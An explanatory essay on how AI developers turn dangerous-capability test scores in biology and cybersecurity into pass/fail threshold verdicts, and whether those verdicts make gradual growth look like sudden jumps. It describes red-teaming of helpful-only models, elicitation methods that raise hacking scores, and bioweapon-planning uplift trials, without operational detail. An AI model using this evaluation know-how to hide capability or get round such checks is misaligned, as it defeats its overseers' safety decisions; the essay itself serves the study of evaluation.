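# Pass/fail verdicts on dangerous AI capability, and whether they make gradual growth look like sudden jumps

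## How a model gets a pass/fail verdict

Before releasing a new AI model, the largest developers test whether it could help someone cause mass deaths, chiefly by making a biological weapon or attacking computer systems. The tests produce graded results, such as the percentage of virology questions the model answers correctly. The public mostly hears a verdict, a statement that the model has, has not, or may have reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a named level of dangerous ability that the company describes in its safety policy and at which it promises stronger safeguards.

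In 2025 two companies applied those stronger safeguards to a released model for the first time. In May Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse of the model and theft of its files. In July OpenAI put ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and runs code for the user, in its "High capability" class for biology and chemistry. Both companies acted without claiming to have shown that their model had the dangerous capability.

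### The tests

A dangerous-capability test gives a model a task that an attacker would need to complete, or a harmless stand-in for one, and grades the outcome. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the technical document released with the model, describes ten such tests in biology. The simplest are question sets. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, poses laboratory problems that combine text and images. In the version Anthropic used, a model earns the point for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic compared its models against this score, the expert baseline.

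Other tests give the model software tools and a long task, such as working through the design and laboratory stages of obtaining a virus. In expert red-teaming, staff with biosecurity experience from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days questioning the model as an adversary might. They gave a written judgement with no pass mark.

Testers run many of these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, because they want to know what the model can do if someone gets around its refusals. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), even thorough testing counts only as a lower bound on the model's capability, since users may later find better ways to prompt or equip it.

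A test score becomes evidence only when somebody decides what score would be worrying. On its long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring, a score above 80% as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold, and anything in between as a reason for more testing. The company distinguishes "rule-out" tests, where a poor result shows that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, where a good result shows that it is above. Most of its tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in testing usually means a trial with human participants. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached the level of concern. The overall verdict therefore rests on many cut-offs for individual tests, and there is no agreed formula for combining them.

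### The thresholds of 2025

Anthropic's threshold was called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines this help by comparing what these people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve using the online resources available in 2023. The comparison assumes they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

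OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry is close to this. A model reaches it when, compared with the tools of 2021, it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Both companies also had a higher threshold, for models that could strengthen a state weapons programme (Anthropic) or help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat (OpenAI), and neither placed its 2025 model there. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 and introduced two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

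Neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" is defined by a number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets the wordings of six companies side by side in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. It concedes that developers must judge for themselves how much help counts as significant, and that this may make it hard to compare companies. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific line for its own threshold, and it kept a confidential list of particular capabilities that would worry it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The thresholds are written in ordinary language, so deciding whether a model's test scores meet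 one is a matter of judgement.

### One model, from testing to announcement

Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in hacking or autonomous work, so as a precaution the company compiled the scores of all of them into one report. The report may therefore describe a model somewhat more able than the one customers received. An internal group, the Frontier Red Team, summarised the findings, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the summary. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who makes sure the company follows its policy, and those two made the decision.

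The evidence was mixed. Deloitte's testers found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the path to a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. On a set of questions about biological weapons, it did about as well as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considered the result of a trial with human participants too close to the threshold to rule out the danger. The two decision-makers concluded that Opus 4 was clearly below the higher threshold, but they could not say it was clearly below CBRN-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model described in the same document, stayed under the ordinary ASL-2 protections.

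The scores do not fully explain the timing, however. Anthropic reports in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready in advance and expected to need practice refining them. In its public announcement, Anthropic added that it had still not determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3, and that it might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold.

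OpenAI's procedure is similar in outline. A report based on automated tests goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For ChatGPT agent, the company also had seven outside experts spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. OpenAI explained its verdict in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) by saying that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High. Each recent improvement might look minor in isolation, but the company believed that several together could carry a model over the threshold.

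### Who has to prove what

A verdict also depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a rule-out burden of proof, safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model is well below the threshold. Under a rule-in burden, they apply only once somebody has shown that the model is over it.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The company acknowledged in a footnote that there might be a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, a situation much like that of Opus 4.

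OpenAI's written framework leans towards a rule-in burden. It requires safeguards for models that reach High capability, although staff are to start work on them earlier if a model looks likely to get there. OpenAI went further with ChatGPT agent, applying the High safeguards even though it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Such a precautionary designation treats a model as over a threshold because the developer cannot show that it is below. OpenAI gave the same reason for gpt-5-thinking, and in 2026 it still wrote of "treating" GPT-5.5 Instant as High, by then in cybersecurity as well as biology.

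News coverage sometimes leaves out the qualification. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) began by saying that the model "might" raise the risk, but the headline omitted that word. Fortune (2025) covered the uncertainty more fully, reporting an explanation from Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, that the company had activated safeguards without definitive evidence.

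The choice of burden of proof can change the date of a verdict even if the models stay the same. Suppose ability climbs steadily over six releases and crosses the line at the fifth. A developer that must rule out the dangerous capability might announce stronger safeguards at the third release, when its tests can no longer do so. A developer that must show the capability is present might wait until the sixth, when an expensive human trial confirms it. In both cases the public sees a single step, but at different releases, even though ability grew steadily.

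The tests of 2025 would lead one to expect something like the early announcement. Epoch AI reviewed eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and argued that a poor result on the usual question sets is a good sign that a model adds little danger, while a good result is highly ambiguous. It did not think the existing tests gave strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but it thought Anthropic was largely justified anyway because the tests could no longer rule out the possibility.

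### Score, uplift and risk

Discussions of these verdicts often conflate three quantities that can behave differently. One is the score a model gets on a particular test, such as the number of questions it answers correctly out of a hundred.

Uplift concerns a person. It is how much better someone does a task with the model than with other resources alone. To measure it, Anthropic had groups of eight to ten participants spend up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had the internet, and the other groups had the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic took the ratio of the averages:

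uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

The group with Opus 4 averaged 63% against 25% for the controls, an uplift of about 2.5. The ratio depends on the controls as much as on the model. If the controls had averaged 50%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of less than 1.3. Anthropic had set an uplift of 5, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, as the sign of significant additional risk. Epoch AI pointed out that with controls at 25%, a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%, which makes sense only if the scale runs past 100%. Trials like this are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies, and only Anthropic has an entry.

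Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in the world. It depends on how many people want to cause that harm, whether they can get a laboratory and materials, whether they have manual skills that no text can teach, and whether the developer's safeguards stop them. Anthropic said that it was not sure how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise, less direct than risk thresholds but easier to measure. A verdict can even lower risk, because it triggers safeguards without changing the model's underlying ability.

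"The shape of growth" can refer to test scores, uplift or risk, and the three need not grow in the same way. Scores might rise by a few points with each release while uplift barely moves, because novices keep failing at one step that the models also get wrong. A model that got that step right could then raise uplift sharply. Scores also flatten as models approach a test's maximum, whatever happens to uplift. Risk might stay low throughout if the main obstacle is access to a laboratory.

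The question is whether yes/no verdicts make steady growth in biological and cyber misuse capability look like sudden jumps, and what the graded results show instead. One view is that capability grows gradually and the jumps come from reporting it through a cut-off. Another is that some jumps are real because certain dangerous abilities arrive abruptly. The third is that a verdict is a decision about when to apply safeguards and should not be read as a measurement of capability.

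## The view that the jumps come from the reporting

On this view, the models of 2025 need not have improved suddenly. Their ability in biology and hacking rose a little with each release, as it had before. Eventually one model's results crossed the threshold companies were using, or came too close to it for anyone to be sure, and the public heard that something new had arrived. The announcement does not show how fast the ability grew, just as the birthday on which a person legally becomes an adult does not show how fast they grew up.

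### Six models and a line at 50

Suppose a company releases six models one after another and gives each the same test, marked out of 100. A model that scores 50 or more gets a "yes". Here are three ways the scores might go.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Accelerating growth | 4 | 10 | 24 | 55 | 80 | 92 |
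| A true jump | 30 | 31 | 32 | 68 | 69 | 70 |
| Verdict in all three cases | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

In the steady series, each model scores ten points higher than the one before. In the accelerating series, the score more than doubles with each release up to the fourth model, and then the gains shrink as it nears the top of the test. In the jump series, the score barely changes over the first three models, rises 36 points with the fourth, and then barely changes again. Someone who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell which series they came from.

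If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and never fall from one model to the next, six models can have about 1.7 billion different score histories. Verdicts based on a single pass mark of 50 reduce these to seven possible records, because the records can differ only in which model passes first, if any does. More than 500 million histories produce the record no, no, no, yes, yes, yes. That record shows only that the third model scored below 50 and the fourth scored at least 50. The gain between them might have been anywhere from one point to 100.

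### How uncertainty moves the date

Verdicts become harder still to interpret once the company has to allow for doubt. Keep the steady series and put the line at 60. Under a plain rule, which compares the score with the line and does nothing else, the verdict flips at the fifth model. A precautionary designation, by contrast, amounts to adding a margin of error to the score first:

plain rule: yes if score ≥ line

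"cannot rule out" rule: yes if score + margin ≥ line

With a margin of 13, the fourth model gets a yes, because 50 + 13 = 63. With a margin of 25, the third model does, because 40 + 25 = 65. The six models are the same in every case, so the yes comes earlier only because the measurement is poorer.

Margins of this size are ordinary. If a test has n independent questions and a model answers a share p of them correctly, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets about half the questions right, the margin is 13 points on a 57-question test and 25 points on a 15-question test. So a company could announce a dangerous capability one release earlier by using a shorter test.

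Under a rule-in burden of proof, the company would subtract the margin instead of adding it. With a margin of 13, a model would need to score 73, and none of the six scores that high.

The margin's effect depends on how scores grow. In the jump series, the fourth model gets the first yes under all three rules, because no model scores between 32 and 68. In the accelerating series, the first yes moves one release earlier, from the fifth model to the fourth, and widening the margin from 13 to 25 moves it no further. In the steady series, it moves by two releases. If growth is gradual, the date of a verdict depends partly on how well the company could measure capability.

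Adding questions to a test can make a model's score more precise, but testers may still not know what the score means for a real attacker. Anthropic (2026), in the post that introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" of this kind in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

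Better measurement can also reverse a verdict. Suppose the fourth model got its yes from a score of 50 and a margin of 13. A longer test that cut the margin to 5 would change the verdict to no, since 55 is below the threshold of 60. The public record would then show a danger that appeared and then disappeared. Anthropic allowed for something like this when it said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Claude Opus 4.

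A verdict can move the other way just as quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported "preliminary evidence" that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the level above High. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet it. The company attributed the change to more evidence and additional evaluations.

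### Other sources of false steps

The public sees a model only when the company releases it. If ability rises steadily by two points a month inside the company, models released five months apart will differ by ten points, but a model released fifteen months after the last one will score thirty points higher. That would look like a jump even to someone who had every score, so publishing scores instead of verdicts wouldn't completely solve the problem.

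Testing inside the company is intermittent too. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public log of policy changes that in October 2024 it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, that developers can't run evaluations constantly. Developers usually compensate with a safety buffer. They pick a test result that should appear some months, or some amount of extra training computation, before the model reaches the real threshold, and act when they see it. Like a margin of error, a buffer makes the recorded date earlier because it lowers the threshold that counts.

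Scores can also leap when testers get better at elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do, for instance by giving it software tools or prompting it to reason in steps. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used such techniques to raise performance on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, by up to twenty times. A company that adopted a technique like this between two releases would report a large gain, although the older model might have achieved much of it with the same technique.

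A verdict can also change because the threshold has been reworded. Anthropic put nine versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, the latest being version 3.4. Version 2.1 added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and version 3.3 revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger the company had in mind. Such changes can be sensible, and Shah and colleagues expect thresholds to keep evolving as society adapts. But if a company lowers its line from 60 to 45, the verdict on the fourth model in the steady series changes from no to yes even though its score stays the same. If the company raises the line, a model can appear to have become safer.

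The record is just as misleading after the first yes. From the fourth model onwards, the steady series goes 50, 60, 70 and the accelerating series goes 55, 80, 92, but both produce only yeses until a model reaches the next threshold, if there is one. Someone who followed only OpenAI's High classification in biology would see a leap in the summer of 2025 and then no growth, and both impressions could be wrong.

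### What a cut-off does to data and to readers

Medical statisticians have written about this problem for decades, because doctors often classify patients as hypertensive or not, or obese or not, though blood pressure and weight vary continuously. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006), a short article in the medical journal BMJ, describes what researchers lose when they analyse data this way.

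The most quoted figure is that splitting patients at the median, so that half count as "high" and half as "low", reduces a study's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real relationship) as much as throwing away a third of the data. For a measurement that follows the bell curve, this is because the split shrinks its correlation with anything else to about 0.80 of its true value, and the amount of useful data shrinks by the square of that, to about 0.64 of the original. Altman and Royston also give an example from liver disease, in which a model predicting how patients would fare explained 31% more of the variation when it used the actual level of bilirubin, a substance in the blood, than when it used only "high" or "low".

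Two of their other points apply directly to AI verdicts. Grouping makes people just on either side of the cut-off look very different when they are very similar. Using only two groups also hides any curve in the relationship, because a straight line always fits two averages. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* (2022), a guide for researchers who use a large German health study, lists the related drawback that grouping produces "biologically unplausible step functions". Risk appears to be level up to the cut-off, jump there, and then stay level, though hardly anyone believes that a patient's risk behaves like this.

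The statisticians criticise cut-offs in analysis, but a company has to make decisions. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* (2012), a guideline for cancer research, accepts that doctors need categories to make decisions but insists that analysts don't need them to study the data. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* (2026), a study of heart patients, goes further and defends cut-offs fixed in advance for datasets with few bad outcomes, where a smooth curve may rest on more assumptions than the data can support. This gives AI companies some defence for acting on cut-offs, because they have no set of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to plot risk against test scores. But it doesn't justify leaving out the scores when describing how models have changed.

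The closest experiments on whether people see jumps in yes/no data come from climate research. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told participants about a fictional town whose residents skated on the lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over eighty years, and others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two sets of data so that the trend was equally strong in both, as they explain in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, their account of the work.

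According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, which summarises the results, people who saw the frozen-or-not graph rated climate change's impact on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, against 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. The gap was similar when the team used records from real lakes. People who saw the frozen-or-not graph also believed the temperature had risen more, although they hadn't seen the temperatures. In a further experiment, the researchers asked about 400 people whether the pattern clearly changed at some point. Of those who saw the yes/no data, 73% said it did, against 56% of those who saw temperatures. The yes/no group's answers also clustered more closely around particular years. Liu and colleagues call this an "illusion" of sudden shifts.

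This is good evidence that yes/no data encourage people to see a break in a gradual trend. The effect might well be larger for AI verdicts, because a lake can freeze one winter, fail to freeze the next and freeze again the year after, which gives some sense of a gradual decline, whereas the verdicts in the six-model example change once and stay changed. However, more than half of the people who saw the temperatures also reported a sudden shift, so showing people graded data does not reliably prevent that impression. The researchers also acknowledge that the lake data may have affected people for other reasons, such as an emotional connection or the ease of reading the graph. And their participants saw eighty years of data at once, while a newspaper reader hears about one model at a time.

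### The verdicts of 2025 in the press

Reporters correctly presented the two verdicts of 2025 as firsts. In TIME, Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025) said that Anthropic's safety policy faced "its first real test" and that Opus 4 came with stricter safety measures than any earlier Anthropic model. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), from the journalist's newsletter Obsolete, also called Opus 4 the first Anthropic model to trigger ASL-3. The TIME article included the qualification, quoting Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying the model was close enough "that we can't rule it out".

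Coverage of ChatGPT agent two months later followed a similar pattern. Nolan (2025), in Fortune, reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as "high" for biological risk. The headline stated that the agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development", and the company's doubts appeared further down in the article. Nolan also quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said that the claim that models only offer information people could find with a search engine might have been true in 2024 but was "definitely not true today". That comparison gives readers a before and an after but no stage in between, even though OpenAI had described its earlier models as on the cusp.

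None of the articles in TIME, Fortune and Semafor gives a test score for the new model or for the one before it. TIME comes closest, reporting Kaplan's remark that Opus 4 did better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Readers of these articles had no way to tell from them whether capability had grown steadily or jumped, though a handful of articles can't show what the public came to believe.

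The companies' own documents describe a more gradual change. Anthropic wrote in its ASL-3 report that models in the near future faced "an increasing risk of meeting this threshold", which means a probability that rises from one model to the next. News coverage focused on the moment the company acted on that risk.

### Who holds the view

Few people defend this view in full, but some organisations that test models support parts of it. Shah and colleagues say that evaluations should ideally capture gradual improvement "rather than through a binary pass-fail approach". They suggest dividing a long task into milestones, so that a model that completes four stages out of ten is distinguishable from one that fails at the start. Their whole safety plan also takes "approximate continuity" as a working assumption, meaning that general ability will not leap if inputs such as computing power and research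 effort increase gradually. They still want developers to define capability thresholds and tie them to concrete scores, because someone has to decide when to add safeguards.

Anthropic expressed a similar belief in 2024, when it admitted that some of its tests had not been designed to provide the safety buffer its policy required. It judged the risk minimal because capability was then improving "more smoothly with scale", but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

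SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, published in August 2026, makes the case for biology. The title refers to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws had alarmed the US government earlier that year. SecureBio expects that a dangerous level of biological ability is unlikely to appear as "a single, clear line" and will more probably emerge along a spectrum of uplift. The reason is that making a pathogen involves obtaining materials, getting access to equipment and doing laboratory work, and a model may help a lot with some of these steps and very little with others. A model that finds a software flaw, by contrast, can often exploit it directly. SecureBio tracks progress with an index that combines several biology tests into one score, and it describes a clear rise across successive generations of models.

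But the same article warns of "a model crossing into dangerous biological capability" and calls on government to build systems that can detect meaningful jumps, so SecureBio evidently doesn't think that gradual growth makes a surprise impossible. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) shows how to describe a model without a verdict. It found that this OpenAI model remained highly capable in biology, with mixed changes compared with earlier models "rather than a distinct step change". A yes/no record would have shown the model as High, like its predecessors, whether or not there had been a step change.

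### How far the argument goes

The six-model example proves that verdicts can't reveal the shape of growth, but not that growth is smooth. The jump series in the table fits the recorded verdicts exactly as well as the steady series does. Inferring from uninformative verdicts that nothing sudden happened is the same mistake as inferring from a yes that something did. False steps are easy to produce, which should lower our confidence in any particular jump, but we need the scores to find out whether it was real.

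Yes/no statements can also show how capability grew if they cover enough lines. Suppose the company in the example announced separate verdicts for lines at 20, 40, 60 and 80. In the steady series, models would cross the first three lines at the first, third and fifth releases and never reach the last. In the accelerating series, they would cross the four lines at the third, fourth, fifth and fifth releases. In the jump series, the first model would already be over 20, the fourth would cross 40 and 60 together, and none would reach 80. Four lines are therefore enough to tell the three histories apart. This agrees with Altman and Royston, who found that the loss of information can be quite small with four or five groups. The problem in 2025 was that only the lower of each company's two lines for biological weapons was at issue.

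The assumption of continuity also has limits. Shah and colleagues take it as a premise, supported mainly by the observation that progress has not looked very discontinuous so far. It concerns general ability, so a narrow skill that matters to an attacker might still arrive abruptly. It also concerns growth relative to inputs. If a developer puts ten times as much computing power into its next model, ability could rise smoothly with computing power and still jump sharply from one release to the next, and the people preparing defences would face a real jump.

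Developers hope that lesser abilities will appear before dangerous ones and serve as a warning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls the assumptions behind this hope unjustifiable, because the gap between the warning and the danger may be smaller than expected, and a model could then acquire both before the next scheduled test. It adds that a better method of elicitation could improve the lesser and the dangerous abilities at the same time. A jump caused by better elicitation may therefore be more than an artifact of testing. If the new method stays in the company's laboratory, the jump in scores reflects better testing, but if attackers can use it as well, what they can do with the model has jumped too, even though the model is the same.

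A related dispute is about the scores themselves. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, as critics of "emergent abilities" have argued. The reporting view is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. SecureBio thinks the dangerous threshold was better defined in cybersecurity, where experts had for years watched models pass the milestones that would make them useful in real attacks, and where a model can carry out the work itself.

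## The view that some jumps are real

Danger can also rise abruptly while test scores climb steadily. Most tests grade skills one at a time, but an attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every stage. A model that handles each stage slightly better than its predecessor may therefore be far more likely to complete the attack. Some abilities may also arrive all at once, for example when a developer connects a chat model to the web. Someone can hold this view and still accept that pass/fail verdicts make some gradual growth look sudden.

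### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model does each one correctly with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. If each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself ten times:

chance of finishing = p¹⁰

If a task has ten independent steps and a model completes each with probability 0.7, its chance of completing the whole task is 0.03. That chance rises to 0.11 when the probability for each step is 0.8, to 0.35 at 0.9 and to 0.60 at 0.95. A test that graded the steps separately would show scores rising from 70% to 95%, which looks like ordinary progress. Someone who needed the whole task done would see the model go from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not.

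A small improvement matters more when the model is already reliable. On a ten-step task, raising the reliability per step, p, by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the chance of finishing at p = 0.5 and about four points at p = 0.9. The effect is stronger on longer tasks. To have an even chance of finishing, a model needs a reliability per step of about 0.93 for ten steps and about 0.98 for 32, so on a long task it can improve for years and still nearly always fail.

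Real results roughly fit this pattern. The research organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work explained METR's data about as well as the more complicated curve METR had fitted. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an AI agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% rate on 15-minute tasks. Given the first estimate, Ord's model would put the 80% rate at tasks of about 19 minutes.

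### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake and that all ten steps depend on the model. Changing either assumption greatly changes the chance of finishing, as this table shows.

| Reliability of each step | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, one try at each | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Ten steps, with a second try after any failure | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
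| Nine such steps with one try, plus one that succeeds one time in ten | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The middle row supports the view that some jumps are real. A model that learned to notice its mistakes and try again could go from 0.11 to 0.66 without getting better at a first attempt, so a test that graded single attempts at single steps would miss the change. There seems to be plenty of room for this kind of gain. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

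The bottom row counts against the idea, at least in biology. If one step needs laboratory skill that the model can't supply, and that step succeeds one time in ten, the overall chance of success can't exceed 0.1, even if the model does everything else perfectly. Raising the reliability of the other nine steps from 0.7 to 0.95 still makes success about fifteen times as likely, but it remains unlikely. Hacking has fewer steps that limit success in this way, and attempts are easier to repeat. If each step has a reliability of 0.8, an attacker who makes ten complete attempts has a 68% chance that at least one succeeds, provided that no defender notices the earlier failures.

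Even without a cap, the curve is steep but continuous. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the chance of finishing from 0.35 to 0.39. The public sees a leap only because there are gaps between releases. A tester who knew the steps and the model's reliability at each one could estimate in advance when the model would be able to finish the whole task, so danger that depends on a chain of steps can grow fast and still be predictable. In practice, testers seldom know all the steps, and the least reliable one matters most.

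Researchers also disagree about how well a constant failure rate describes AI agents. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), no longer assumes a constant rate and now thinks that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed, which would make long tasks easier to complete and the curve less steep. Zhao, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), replies that METR's curve can't support this conclusion, because if some tasks are harder than others, the average failure rate across tasks will appear to fall even when the rate within every task is constant.

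Zhao addresses this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. In METR's data, a model's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. If the runs were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. This suggests that a model can often either do a particular task or not do it, and that intermediate success rates are less common than p¹⁰ implies. A model's success at one specific attack could therefore change more sharply from one release to the next than the formula predicts, while the average over many tasks moved slowly. The evidence isn't firm, because runs that testers launch together may share the same faults, and Zhao's results for METR's newer data depend on how METR obtained the human times.

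### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same formula was central to an earlier argument about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

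A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as part of a word or a few digits. Suppose the chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly as models get bigger. If the correct answer is L tokens long and the marker accepts only a perfect answer, accuracy is about p to the power L, which stays near zero and then rises sharply. If the marker instead counts the wrong tokens in the same answers, the expected number is about L × (1 − p), which falls smoothly.

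Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the way answers are marked can create apparent jumps, using OpenAI's GPT-3 family and sums such as adding two four-digit numbers. Performance jumped when only exact answers counted, but improved steadily when the same answers were marked by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got a few right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, the researchers found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of marking. They also created jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough measure. But they said that none of this shows that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

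Later researchers found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on two multiple-choice exams during training, using a graded measure, the probability they gave to the correct option. Performance still rose sharply once a model's overall prediction error fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise disputes the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" when researchers change the metric.

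*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a mechanism for sudden jumps. It studied Pythia, a set of small language models with copies saved throughout training, using five model sizes with ten random starting points each. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied at random, though it came sooner on average in larger models. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier parts of the text to attend to. Transplanting those attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump enabled that copy to do the task too.

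This is good evidence that a narrow skill can switch on abruptly inside a model. It's weaker evidence about dangerous capability, because the skills were elementary and the largest of these models had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Overall prediction error falls smoothly during training, as one would expect from an average over many small skills, and a hard hacking test also draws on many of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the metric as an explanation to rule out before asking whether a sharp transition is real.

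Whether a jump in misuse capability is real depends on whether the task tolerates mistakes in practice. Giving credit for four correct digits out of five makes sense when tracking progress in arithmetic, but paying a bill requires every digit of the account number. The jump in p to the power L is an artefact if the test requires perfection but the actual task doesn't, and real if both do. Many attacks fall in between, since an intruder who gets most of the way through a network may already have done some damage.

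### Abilities that arrive with new equipment

Under the chain formula, a model that cannot attempt one step has no chance of finishing the whole task, however good it is at the other steps. Suppose a model does nine steps with a reliability of 0.95 each but cannot do the tenth. If its developer adds a tool that lets it do the tenth equally well, its chance of finishing goes from 0 to 0.60, with no version in between. A release like ChatGPT agent could cause such a change. New tools often work badly at first, though, and one that succeeded three times in ten would raise the chance only to 0.19.

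Cybersecurity tests confirm that equipment can matter as much as the model. The security firm XBOW had ten experts test Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model Anthropic announced. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) reports that removing access to the running system hurt the results more than removing the source code, even on tests where the flaw was entirely in the code.

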